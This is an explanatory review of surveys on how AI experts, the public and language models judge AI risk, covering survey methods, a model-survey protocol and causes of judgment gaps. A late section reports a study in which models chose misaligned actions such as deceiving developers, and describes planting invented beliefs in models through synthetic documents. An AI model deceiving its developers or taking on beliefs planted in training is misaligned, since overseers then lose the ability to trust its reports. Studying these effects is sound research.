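| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is one of several ways in which AI advances could lead to extinction, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. Yet its median was 10%, compared with 5% for the first. No individual contradicted themselves, because each person saw only one version. But random assignment should have made the groups alike, and the difference in means is more than twice its standard error. Naming a mechanism probably made extinction easier to imagine.

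Katja Grace, who led the survey, told Scientific American that at least one survey should find out whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. Her organisation, AI Impacts, defends the survey more fully in its *FAQ*. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. Half the respondents rated everyday dangers such as misinformation before they were asked about extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few can have left in protest. Among respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, the median estimate was again 5%.

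Dietterich's refusal points to a gap in this defence, because people who open the survey, dislike it and leave without answering don't count as dropouts. AI Impacts mentions a tiny informal poll from a later round, which suggested that perhaps 10% of those who didn't take part had stayed away because of their opinions. About 85% of the people invited didn't respond, so 10% of them would be about 8.5% of everyone invited. If all of these people would have answered zero, and the other non-respondents think like the respondents, the true median would lie near the 45th percentile of the answers received. According to AI Impacts, the answer at that percentile was still 5%, so refusals on this scale would hardly have changed the headline figure.

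People who had given the topic little thought, having discussed it a few times at most, gave the same typical answer as everyone else, so committed worriers probably didn't produce the 5%. But for many of those who had thought little about it, "5%" may just be a way of writing "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". With this format, their estimates of existential risk from AI fell by nearly six orders of magnitude.

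AI Impacts replies that this effect has turned up only once, that someone with a minuscule probability in mind would type 0 or 1 rather than 5, and that people who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or slightly higher numbers. These points are reasonable, and the survey is good evidence that most AI researchers in 2023 didn't dismiss the risk, though poor evidence that the risk is 5% rather than 1% or 15%. Dietterich is right that most respondents probably didn't analyze the risk carefully.

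### Why 3% and 5% don't conflict

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a June and July 2024 survey of 4,260 AI researchers that avoided asking for probabilities. It included the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 who wrote something, 3% named existential risk. Malicious use came first with 11%, followed by misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%). In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam answers, "Our survey suggests not".

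The survey doesn't support that answer because it made people rank their concerns. All 3,718 researchers could have given extinction a 5% probability without any of them naming it as a top concern, if each was more worried about something else, such as faked videos disrupting the next election. The 2023 survey found both attitudes in one population, with 86% thinking that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern and half giving extinction or disempowerment a probability of at least 5%.

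The 3% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. Karanam did most of the coding by hand, and the final scheme had about 50 categories. Alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%) were all counted separately from existential risk (3.4%). Together the five categories come to as much as 12%, or somewhat less if some answers fell into several of them. A combined category could therefore have ranked above malicious use (10.6%), which came first. But malicious use could also be merged with related categories, and nearly 25% of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. However one sorts the answers, most researchers worry more about what people do with AI than about AI escaping human control.

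### Four comparisons with the public

Surveys that ask experts and the public matching questions are better evidence of a gap than medians from unrelated surveys. Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* is part of a 2025 report on US experts and adults. O'Donovan and colleagues reused several questions from earlier surveys of the UK public so they could compare the answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the eighth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in 2025 and also includes superforecasters and members of the public. Loakman and Lin's *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), the newest of these studies, compares AI practitioners with everyone else.

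| Comparison | Experts | Public | Dates of the surveys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 1,013 AI experts in the US | More than 5,000 US adults | 2024 |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 researchers worldwide | UK adults, mainly from the national statistics office's survey | Experts 2024, public 2023 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Panel from industry, academia and policy | Members of the public on the same panel | April and May 2026 |
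| Loakman and Lin | 76 academics and industry professionals | 212 people, mostly in Europe | 2025 |

Three of the four asked whether AI's long-term impact on society or the country would be positive:

| Comparison | Experts who said positive | Public who said positive | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 56% | 17% | 39 points |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 57.5% | 42% | 15.5 points |
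| Loakman and Lin | 33% | 10% | 23 points |

Experts were more positive than the public in every comparison, which makes the direction of this gap one of the firmer findings in the field. The size of the gap is less certain. The experts in the first two rows gave nearly the same answer, but the gap in the second row is less than half as large because the public there was much more positive. US opinion is unlikely to have improved that much between 2024 and 2026, when other polls showed it getting worse. A likelier reason is that people who agree to make repeated forecasts about AI are not typical of the public. An unrepresentative sample of the public can distort the gap as badly as a poor choice of experts, though researchers tend to worry more about who counts as an expert.

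The third row shows the same problem on the expert side. Loakman and Lin's practitioners were 23 points less positive than Pew's experts, a gap as large as the one between those practitioners and Loakman and Lin's own public sample. Loakman and Lin recruited participants through university mailing lists, social media, Reddit and a website where people fill in each other's surveys, and 30% of their public sample worked in technology. Every difference they tested was statistically significant, but a significance test doesn't correct for the bias introduced by volunteers who took part because they had something to say about AI.

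Among the public, 83% considered AI's current impact negative and 77% expected it to be negative in the long term. Among the 76 practitioners, the figures were 46% and 51%, but that difference is only about four people, so it may mean nothing.

O'Donovan and colleagues found that only 9% of the researchers they surveyed thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits, compared with 28% of the UK public. Less than 1% of the researchers, but 36% of the public, believed that AI couldn't have a positive impact on people's lives. The comparison is imprecise because the public answered in 2023 and the researchers, who were in 92 countries, answered a year later. However, the UK-based researchers' answers didn't differ substantially from the others', so nationality is unlikely to explain the gap.

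### Where the gap is large, small or reversed

The word "gap" suggests a single distance between experts and the public, but it varies a great deal by topic:

| Topic | Experts | Public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job losses | Less worried | More worried | Large |
| AI can't have a positive impact on people's lives | Under 1% | 36% | Large |
| AI will make people better at solving problems | 73% | 49% | Large |
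| Misinformation | Among the top concerns | Among the top concerns | Small |
| AI will make people worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68% | 67% | Small |
| AI-driven disaster by 2050 (50 deaths or $100 billion), median probability | 62% | 35% | Reversed |

The public and experts differ most over AI's benefits and its effect on livelihoods. Pew Research Center found that the public worried more than experts about job loss. Experts worry about it too, though, and jobs ranked fourth among researchers' greatest worries in O'Donovan and colleagues' open question. In the German survey by Brauner and colleagues, most of the difference in how the two groups valued AI came from how useful they thought it would be.

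Experts and the public agree most clearly about misinformation. Pew Research Center reports high concern about inaccurate information in both groups. O'Donovan and colleagues found the same top three harms among researchers and the UK public: disinformation, use of data without consent and cybercrime. The lists differed only in fourth place, where the public put worse customer service and the researchers put reduced social interaction. People in Loakman and Lin's survey also judged the reliability of information more negatively than any other area. These three surveys had similar results despite quite different samples, so the agreement probably doesn't depend on how any one of them found its experts.

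In the last row, experts see more danger than the public does. This suggests that they aren't simply optimists, and that they may expect AI to have larger effects, both good and bad. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to place AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the experts' average in 2026 was 8.06 and the public's was 7.25. A survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, which O'Donovan and colleagues summarise, is consistent with this explanation. It classed 41% of the scientists as seeing both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21% of the public.

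Differences in how many people answer "don't know" can create an apparent reversal between experts and the public. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 47% of academic researchers wanted AI companies to get explicit permission before training models on people's text or images, compared with 37% of the UK public. But a quarter of the public answered "don't know", compared with 5% of the researchers, and without those answers the share is about half in both groups. Loakman and Lin found a gap in the opposite direction on a similar question, with 90% of the public and 64% of practitioners against training on public data without explicit consent. The surveys therefore don't consistently show that either group cares more about consent.

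None of the four comparisons provides matched estimates from experts and the public of the probability of extinction, the figure that gets the most attention, so it remains unknown whether the two groups differ on it, or in which direction.

### A checklist for judging a claimed gap

1. **Did both groups answer the same question?** Small changes in wording can matter more than group membership. In the 2023 survey, researchers put an even chance of machines outperforming humans at all *tasks* at 2047, but an even chance of full automation of all *occupations* at 2116. If one of these questions had gone to experts and the other to the public, the result would have looked like a disagreement of almost 70 years. The answer options need to match as well, including "don't know".

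2. **Did they answer at the same time?** On the ten-level scale, the experts' average rose by 0.20 in nine months, the superforecasters' by 0.39 and the public's by 0.07. Comparing experts from 2026 with a public sample from 2025 would therefore overstate the gap. An old expert survey is a particular problem for AI, because the systems that respondents had in mind may be several generations out of date.

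3. **Does the question cover the same period?** In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The medians were close, at 3.4 hours for experts and 3 hours for the public. Asked when AI would manage tasks of eight hours, the experts said 2030 and the public 2037. A near deadline can hide a disagreement that a distant one reveals. (Before the survey had even closed, a new model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, so the public's forecast for December was already too low in May.)

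4. **How many people responded, and why did the others not?** Check first what the rate counts. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, which matches the 7,595 people who started their survey out of 99,516 invited. AI Impacts puts the same survey's rate at 4%, which matches the 4,260 responses in the analysis. A low rate does little harm if people were merely busy. It does more if they stayed away because of their views on AI, so look for a vague invitation, a payment for taking part and some comparison with the people who didn't respond.

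5. **Who counts as an expert?** Find out whether the experts build AI systems, study the risks or make forecasts, and whether they volunteered. Also look for who is missing. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected that the 2023 survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics. If the gap changes direction when another plausible group of experts takes their place, the claim should name the group and not speak of "experts" in general.

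6. **Who counts as the public?** A sample recruited on Reddit and a representative sample of adults can differ by as much as experts and lay people do. Where the public's answer is far from what national polls find on the same question, suspect the sample before concluding anything about the gap.

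## Asking AI systems to judge AI risk

Language models are much easier to survey than experts. In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 models the extinction question from the 2023 researcher survey, and all 3,330 queries cost about $35. About 97% of the queries produced a usable answer, whereas about 15% of the researchers invited in 2023 responded.

A model's answers are hard to interpret because it will produce a number for almost any question, and that number may change with the wording, the language or the settings. Researchers have to vary all three before they can treat the result as the model's stable judgment of AI risk.

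### A protocol for surveying models

1. Copy the question and the answer format from the human survey, so that a difference in wording can't pass for a difference between people and models. Kauk copied the question word for word, but the same message also asked for a 90% interval, the most likely of four causes and a short explanation. A model processes the whole message before it answers, so every estimate came after descriptions of engineered pathogens, autonomous weapons and deceptive AI. The researchers' question had no such list. When the 2023 survey named a mechanism, the researchers' median was 10% instead of 5%, so the list may have raised the models' estimates too. Asking for the probability alone in some of the runs would show whether it did.

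2. Query many models from many developers, and choose them by a rule fixed in advance. Otherwise one company's training choices can look like a trait of AI systems in general. Kauk started with 344 models on OpenRouter, a platform that sells access to models from many companies, and left out 95, including those built for coding, role play or translation.

3. Repeat every query in a new conversation, because models choose their words partly at random and any one answer may be unusual. In Kauk's data, lasting differences between models and settings accounted for 54% of the variance in single answers, and chance accounted for the rest. For the average of five runs, the share rose to 5 × 0.54 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.54), or 85%.

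4. Paraphrase the question, to find out whether the answer depends on one particular phrase. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote five versions of each of their 20 requests for advice. A paraphrase has to keep the same event and deadline, so "Will AI kill everyone?" can't stand in for a question that also covers disempowerment. Kauk used only one wording.

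5. Ask in several languages, since a model may have learned different views of AI from Chinese text than from English text. Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, simulated people's choices between risky options and compared them with real answers, including some from Nanjing and Hong Kong. The simulated choices were further from the real ones when the prompt was in Chinese. Kauk's survey was in English only. A second translator should translate each version back, because a mistranslation could also produce a difference between languages.

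6. Start with the default settings, which are what most users get, and then vary them. Kauk ran each model at every level of reasoning it offers, meaning how much it works through a problem in writing before it answers. Chat apps usually add hidden instructions that tell the model it is an AI assistant, which might matter for a question about AI. Kauk's queries had no such instructions, so the same model could answer differently in an app.

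7. Record refusals and failures. If models trained to avoid speculation refuse to give a number, the average describes only the others. Of Kauk's 110 unusable answers, 70 were technical failures, 36 lacked data in the required format and four had missing or invalid values. Refusals would fall into the last two groups, so they made up at most about 1% of all queries. Six models never gave a valid answer, and Kauk left them out.

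Researchers should also save the exact version of each model and the date, because developers replace models often and sometimes keep the name.

### What 241 models answered

Besides having a higher median and a lower mean than the researchers, the models agreed with one another far more:

| | 241 models, November 2026 | 1,321 AI researchers, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
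| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

The researchers answered three years before the models and may have changed their minds since. The table therefore can't show whether models now put the risk higher or lower than researchers do.

It also makes the models' answers look slightly more alike than they are, because each model's figure is an average of five runs. The standard deviation for single answers would be about 5.8 points (4.6 × √(0.85 ÷ 0.54)), which is still only a quarter of the researchers' figure.

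More expensive models gave higher estimates. For a typical model, Kauk calculates that the estimate rises from 7.0% at a price of $0.03 per million input tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) to 13.2% at $16. Although price is a rough proxy for capability, the release dates don't support capability as the explanation. Newer models are usually more capable than older ones at the same price, but their estimates were not significantly higher once Kauk adjusted for price. The data are still compatible with a modest yearly rise. Another possible explanation is that large, expensive models have retained more of the published literature on AI risk.

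Newer models agreed more closely with one another. The standard deviation of estimates was 5.5 points among models released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 points among later ones. Models from Chinese developers gave somewhat higher estimates than those from US developers, but a joint test of the regional differences was not statistically significant.

Longer reasoning widened the models' 90% intervals without changing their best estimates. Compared with medium reasoning, the upper end of the interval was 1.5 points lower when models didn't reason and 2.7 points higher when they reasoned as much as possible. The lower end hardly changed.

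When Kauk asked models for the most likely cause of human extinction or permanent disempowerment, 88% of their answers were loss of control over AI, 10% were competitive pressure, about 1% were organisational failures and almost none were malicious use. These results are not directly comparable with Quinnipiac's poll, in which about half of Americans worried more about human misuse than about AI agents, because Quinnipiac's question covered harm to humanity more broadly. Kauk's question favours loss of control as an answer, since an AI that permanently disempowers humanity is almost by definition out of human control. A fair comparison would give people Kauk's four options.

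### How a model can rate the risk high and still promote AI

Other studies find that models' answers favour AI, even though a 10% chance of catastrophe sounds like a reason to be wary of it. *Towards New Benchmark for AI Alignment & Sentiment Analysis* (Bojic, Seychell and Cabarkapa, 2025) gave seven models a questionnaire about artificial general intelligence, AI that would match people across most intellectual tasks. On a five-point scale from negative to positive, the models scored between 3.32 and 4.12, with GPT-4 the highest, while three samples of people averaged 2.97. The models are now several generations old, so the result may not hold for current ones.

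Trabelsi and colleagues asked 11 newer models for the five best investments, fields of study, careers or startup ideas. AI appeared in 75% of the lists, usually in first place. This figure alone doesn't prove bias, because nobody knows how often AI belongs in such lists. The prompts also asked for the "top" or "most promising" options at the moment, and that wording makes models recommend AI more often.

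Their salary experiment is stronger evidence because the models' estimates can be checked against official records. The models estimated the pay for real US jobs from the title, occupation, location, industry and a few other details. Replacing an ordinary job title with an AI-related one, with everything else unchanged, raised the estimate by about 10%. In the official records, the AI jobs paid only 2.7% more than the jobs they were matched with, so the models exaggerated a real difference. All 11 models overestimated salaries more for AI jobs than for comparable jobs. They also overestimated the number of degrees and certificates that AI programmes award, by 28% relative to other computing programmes.

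None of this contradicts an estimate of 10%, because engineers working on a technology powerful enough to threaten humanity would probably also be well paid. Similarly, human experts are more optimistic than the public about AI's long-term impact but give higher estimates of the chance of an AI-driven disaster.

A model's risk estimate isn't enough to predict what it will recommend. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) had six models and 100 people steer a drone through wind, assess emergency patients and invest money. In each task, participants rated the danger from 0 to 100 and also made a decision. At the same level of perceived danger, some models acted more cautiously than others, and five of the six ranked in nearly the same order of caution across the three tasks. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large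 Language Models* (2025) reports a wider gap between judgment and choice. On questionnaires, models expressed more concern than people about many kinds of risk, but their answers about taking those risks were often less cautious than people's.

The two kinds of prompt probably also draw on different writing. Articles about careers and investments often praise AI, and few articles discuss both salaries and extinction. A model that answers each question by imitating the texts on its subject would produce both results without comparing them. This matters because chatbots can influence their users' opinions, and a user who asks only for career advice will see only the favourable part.

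If something like the affect heuristic applied to models, those that favour AI most should give the lowest risk estimates. Researchers could check this by comparing the two measures across models. With only the 11 models that Trabelsi and colleagues tested, the correlation would have to be about 0.6 or stronger to be statistically significant, so it would be better to give both sets of questions to a hundred models or more.

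### Where the 10% might come from

Kauk thinks the models' answers are unlikely to be independent judgments and discusses several possible sources, more than one of which could apply. The simplest is that models repeat published estimates. Some of their explanations refer to surveys and experts, which suggests this. The 10% figure matches the researchers' median for the version of the question about losing control of AI, but not their median or mean for the version the models received.

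Models might instead average over everything people have written about AI, including arguments and stories that contain no numbers. Averages vary less than individual opinions, which could explain why the models agree so closely. For example, if you repeatedly averaged the answers of 25 randomly chosen researchers, the averages would have a standard deviation of 23 ÷ √25 = 4.6 points, the same as the models'. But those averages would centre on 16.2%, so the models can't simply be averaging answers like the researchers'.

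Alignment training could also push models towards a moderate figure. It is part of post-training, the stage in which developers turn a model that continues text into a helpful and cautious assistant. An answer of 10% neither dismisses the danger nor sounds alarmist. If companies train their models in similar ways, the models will give similar answers.

If models have some grasp of how capable they are, their estimates might still contain information that no human survey does. But the extinction question is mostly about future systems and how companies and governments will handle them, so even perfect knowledge of its own abilities would give a model only a small part of the answer.

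Separating these causes would require training otherwise identical models on different text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues did this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) to study how models behave. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on text with most discussion of AI filtered out. They trained two more on ordinary text plus invented documents about AI systems, which behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's. All four models then received the same post-training.

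Before post-training, the model trained on ordinary text chose a misaligned action, such as deceiving its developers, in 45% of test scenarios, compared with 31% for the model trained on filtered text. The documents about well-behaved AI reduced the rate to 9%, and much of that advantage remained after post-training. The model trained on extra documents about badly behaved AI did worse than the ordinary-text model before post-training but better afterward. An experiment on risk estimates should therefore test models at both stages, because post-training may reverse the effect of a text.

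Such an experiment would need three versions of the training text: one complete, one without published estimates of AI risk, and one without any discussion of AI. Each possible cause predicts a different result:

| Possible cause | What should change the estimate |
|---|---|
| Published estimates | Removing the published estimates alone |
| Averaging over human writing | Removing the rest of the discussion of AI |
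| Alignment training | Post-training, whichever text the model learned from |
| Self-knowledge | Differences in measured ability, even without the published estimates |

The last row requires models of several sizes. Tice and colleagues' models had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and a weak model has few dangerous abilities to know about. Training each one still took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip. Before post-training, models tend to continue a question instead of answering it, so researchers would have to present the question in a form such as a questionnaire with the last answer missing.

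Cheaper experiments could answer parts of the question. Some developers release a model both before and after post-training, and comparing the two versions' estimates would show what post-training changes. Researchers could also teach a model an invented fact by training it further on synthetic documents, a method that *Believe It or Not* (2025) examines. The paper reports that the documents work best when they agree with one another and state the fact directly, and that realism matters much less. One copy of a model could be trained on documents about a fictitious survey in which researchers put the risk at 30%, and another copy on documents about one in which they put it at 1%. If the copies' own estimates then moved towards those figures, that would show that published figures can drive a model's answer, but not that they produced the original 10%. Nobody appears to have tried any of these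 experiments with the extinction question.

### Models as stand-ins for people

Kauk's models answered as themselves, but other researchers use models to simulate people who are slow or expensive to recruit. The narrow spread of models' answers is a problem for this use. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) compares simulated answers to the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, with real ones. Without post-training, Llama 3.1 70B's answers were 1.22 times as spread out as people's. In one series of models, the first stage of post-training removed about half the spread and raised accuracy by only about one percentage point. Every post-trained model in the comparison gave less varied answers than people did.

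For AI risk, the missing variety includes the high estimates, which matter most. About one in 20 researchers put the probability of extinction or disempowerment at 70% or more. A simulated sample without these answers could have the right median but a mean that is much too low.

Post-training is not the only reason for the narrow spread. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) also finds it in ordinary statistical prediction models, which have no alignment training. The best way to predict a person's answer from a few facts is to stay close to the average. Removing the safety training from two language models slightly increased the variety of one model's answers and reduced the other's by about a third.

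Descriptions of individual people don't help much either. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) measured how well language models predicted the responses of 208,021 participants in behavioural experiments. Adding details such as a participant's age, gender, nationality and education changed the accuracy by no more than 0.02 standard deviations. Models predicted people less well after post-training than before it, and in one model family the gap grew from 0.02 to 0.16 standard deviations over four generations. These were experiments, not opinion polls, but they give little reason to expect that a model told to answer as a retired teacher from Ohio will match any actual retired teacher.

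It may be better to ask a model to estimate a poll's overall results, such as the percentage of US adults who would choose each answer, than to ask it to answer as individual members of the population. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) compares the two approaches and finds that post-trained models are better at estimating the distribution of answers. Among the models tested, Claude Opus 4.6 made the best estimates. However, a model may have seen a published poll's results in training, so the method needs testing on unpublished polls.

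Some studies have used models in place of experts on cybersecurity. *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (Pinto, Labaki and Miani, 2026) described a company's security practices in 18 areas and asked 50 professionals and five models to rate the risk in each from 0 to 10. The models gave lower ratings on average (1.94, compared with 3.60 for the professionals). But the two groups' ratings correlated at 0.81, so they mostly agreed about which areas were riskier.

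Pinto and colleagues conclude that the models underestimate risk, which assumes that the professionals are right. Senior professionals and specialists gave higher ratings (3.87) than their less experienced colleagues (3.12), which gives this assumption some support. But the company was invented, so there is no record of attacks to check the ratings against. Most of the descriptions were reassuring, and professionals may have learned to distrust what companies report about their own security, while models may accept it.

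For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Murray, Quarks and colleagues asked nine experts how much AI would help criminals carry out ransomware attacks, in which they lock a victim's data and demand payment. The researchers then put the same questions to a model playing five different experts. For probabilities, such as the chance that one step of an attack succeeds, the model's estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average. For quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage, they were up to 70% lower. Estimates of the number of attackers can differ more because, unlike probabilities, they have no fixed upper limit. The simulated experts also disagreed less than the real ones, as expected, since one model played all five.

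In both studies the models rated cyber risk lower than the experts did, whereas Kauk's models put the risk of extinction above the researchers' median. So no general correction, such as adding two points, would turn a model's risk rating into a human one. Researchers have to check the model's ratings for each kind of hazard against enough human ratings. Driessen, Dodou and colleagues examined how well a model predicts the risk that people see in traffic images in *Putting ChatGPT vision (GPT-4V) to the test*. They had ratings from about 650 people for each of 210 images, so chance had little effect on the human averages.

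Language models can also help predict ratings that nobody has collected. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024) tested this in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*. They used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words and that a program learns from large amounts of text. They fitted a statistical model to people's ratings of about 900 hazards and used it to predict the ratings of 100 others. Depending on the program, text embeddings explained 68% to 72% of the variance in average perceived risk. Adding data on the words people associate with each hazard raised this to 79%, close to the 82% explained by people's ratings on the nine psychometric scales.

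Much of what makes a hazard seem risky to people is therefore present in how they write and talk about it. But the researchers fitted the predictions to human ratings, so the predictions describe what people think, not how an AI system itself judges the risk.

### Putting the dread and unknown scales to models

No published study appears to have used the dread and unknown scales to measure how language models rate the risks of AI. The Basel Risk Norms, a data set by Hussain and colleagues, provide a human baseline. They contain people's ratings of 1,004 hazards, including artificial intelligence, on all nine scales. These ratings could be used to place AI on the map of dread and unknown risk, but they date from 2024 or earlier and don't distinguish chatbots from autonomous weapons.

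With so many hazards, the factors differed from the usual ones. The first factor accounted for most of the variance in the ratings and correlated at 0.82 with perceived risk. It included dread and fatality, but also some of the scales that normally define unknown risk. The second factor explained only slightly more variance than the third, fourth or fifth. A researcher who compares models with people should therefore calculate the factors from the human ratings and apply the same weights to the models' ratings. If each group had its own factors, "dread" might mean something different for each.

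The models should rate AI along with a few dozen other hazards, using the same wording that people saw. The scales require different kinds of judgment. One is about whether the risk is known to science, which a model can judge from what it has learned about the world. The dread scale is about whether people can think calmly about the risk. A model can answer it without feeling anything, but its answer is a prediction about people. If models and the public give AI the same dread score, the models may only have predicted correctly how the public feels.

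Each scale also has to appear in both directions, because models tend to favor one end of it. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a personality questionnaire in which some items describe a trait and others its opposite. People who agree with "I worry about things" tend to disagree with "I keep my cool". Models that gave high ratings to one kind of item tended to give high ratings to the other. This preference for one end of the scale accounted for 81% to 90% of the differences between models and 9% to 16% of the differences between people. Five models gave the same number for every item. The preference was weaker in the most capable models but didn't disappear.

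Researchers can remove this bias by asking the question twice, with the ends of the scale swapped the second time. Suppose a model gives AI a 6 when 1 means calm and 7 means great dread, and a 4 when the ends are swapped. If the first answer were unbiased, the second would have been 2. Meyer and colleagues' method corrects the rating by adding half the difference between the two answers to the midpoint of 4, which gives 4 + (6 − 4) ÷ 2 = 5. The bias is the average of the two answers minus the midpoint, or (6 + 4) ÷ 2 − 4 = 1, so the first version alone would have overstated the dread rating by one point.

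A survey of this kind would cost about $660 for 20 models, at the rate of about a cent per query that Kauk paid. Each model would need 3,150 queries to rate 30 classic hazards and five items for AI and its uses on nine scales, in both directions, with five runs each.

A thousand runs of one model don't count as a thousand respondents. They show precisely how that model answers one prompt, but not how other models would answer it, just as asking one person the same question a thousand times doesn't show what the public thinks. Running ten models 100 times each is only slightly better. If lasting differences between models account for 54% of the variance, as they did for Kauk's question, the 1,000 answers carry about as much information about models in general as 1,000 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.54), or 18, independent ones. Five runs each of 241 models give 1,205 answers, worth about 380 independent ones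 by the same formula. Even 380 is too high, because the 241 models came from only 33 developers, and models from one developer often share training data and methods.

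## Finding out why the judgments differ

In 2024, AI experts in the United States were 39 percentage points more likely than the US public to expect AI to have a positive impact on the country. Experts know more about AI than the public does, but they are also mostly men, many of them earn their living from AI, and they chose to work on it, perhaps because they already liked it. Any of these differences could produce a gap on its own. The cause matters because different causes need different remedies. A clear explanation of how AI works might reassure people who misunderstand it, but it wouldn't reassure people who expect somebody else to get the profits.

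### What studies of other hazards found

*Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) reviewed the nine empirical studies that had compared experts with lay people. The review found little evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public or more accurately. The early studies had methodological weaknesses. In the later ones, the two groups also differed in social and demographic traits that correlate with risk judgments, so expertise may have had nothing to do with the results. Experts and lay people may still judge risk differently, but none of these studies compared them well enough to show whether they do.

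Experts and lay people differ in what they know. *Intuitive toxicology* surveyed members of the Society of Toxicology and lay people about basic concepts and assumptions in toxicology, and found large differences. But people can disagree about how chemicals cause harm and still be equally worried about them.

Sjöberg (2006), in *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication*, argues that experts' risk judgments have the same structure as the public's and are usually about as high. (*Rating the Risks* found otherwise in 1979, but with only 15 experts.) The exception, according to Sjöberg, is that experts rate a risk drastically lower than the public does when they are responsible for managing it.

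CARISMAND's *The difference in perceptions of risk between experts and non-experts* (2018), from a research project on culture and disasters, describes a 1994 study that fits this exception. Experts on nuclear waste and radiation rated the risks of all nuclear hazards as low, but rated radon, a radioactive gas from the ground, as high as the public did. If knowing about radiation lowered people's risk ratings, these experts should have rated radon low too. One difference is that the nuclear industry is responsible for its waste, while nobody is responsible for radon.

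For AI, the exception would mean that people who build the systems see less danger than people who know as much but don't build them. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) offers a hint of this. In its survey, 63% of experts at private companies expected AI to have a positive impact on the country, compared with 55% of those at universities. That 8-point gap is small next to the 39 points between experts and the public. AI safety leaders don't fit the pattern at all, since managing the risk is their job and they still gave higher estimates than AI researchers in general.

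### Knowledge and familiarity

If knowledge explains the gap between experts and the public, well-informed lay people should answer more like experts than other lay people do, and learning about AI should make people more optimistic. But *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) cites a study in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw greater risks, while people who had used it tended to recognise its benefits. A survey question about "familiarity" does not separate knowledge from use. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of earlier research, reports that computer literacy can make algorithms seem fairer, but that people familiar with the tasks AI takes over may support it less.

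In 2024, 98% of the experts whom McClain and colleagues surveyed had tried a chatbot, compared with a third of US adults. Among those who had tried one, 61% of the experts but only 33% of the public found it extremely or very helpful. Experts may pick better tasks for a chatbot, or they may forgive its mistakes because they like the technology. Chatbot use has grown since 2024, while Quinnipiac's polls show Americans becoming more pessimistic about AI, so a lack of experience is unlikely to be the main reason the public and experts judge AI differently.

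Surveying people before and after they learn something would give better evidence about the effect of knowledge. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* comes close to this design. After a talk and a two-sided conversation at Harvard, the audience's median probability of existential risk rose from 50% to 70%. People who were more familiar with the subject tended to change their estimates less (a correlation of −0.38), perhaps because fewer of the arguments were new to them. But some people may have moved less because they started near the top of the scale. The study also had no control group, and a course on machine learning might have had a different effect from a talk about existential risk. This audience became more worried after learning more, which doesn't help explain why experts are more optimistic than the public.

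Public ignorance alone doesn't explain the differences in forecasts about jobs either. In Pew Research Center's *Public and expert predictions for AI's next 20 years*, 73% of both the public and the experts expected AI to reduce the number of cashiers. The public was more likely than the experts to expect losses among teachers (43% against 31%), but much less likely to expect them among truck drivers (33% against 62%). If people feared whatever they didn't understand, they should have expected more losses than the experts in every occupation. The gap on truck drivers seems to reflect a difference in information, or at least in how seriously each group took driverless trucks in 2024.

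### Trust in companies and regulators

The public might trust AI companies less than experts do, or it might rely more on trust when it judges risk. The first possibility can't explain much in the United States. McClain and colleagues found that 59% of the public and 55% of experts had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and that 62% of the public and 53% of experts had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. These differences of 4 and 9 points are too small to produce a 39-point gap.

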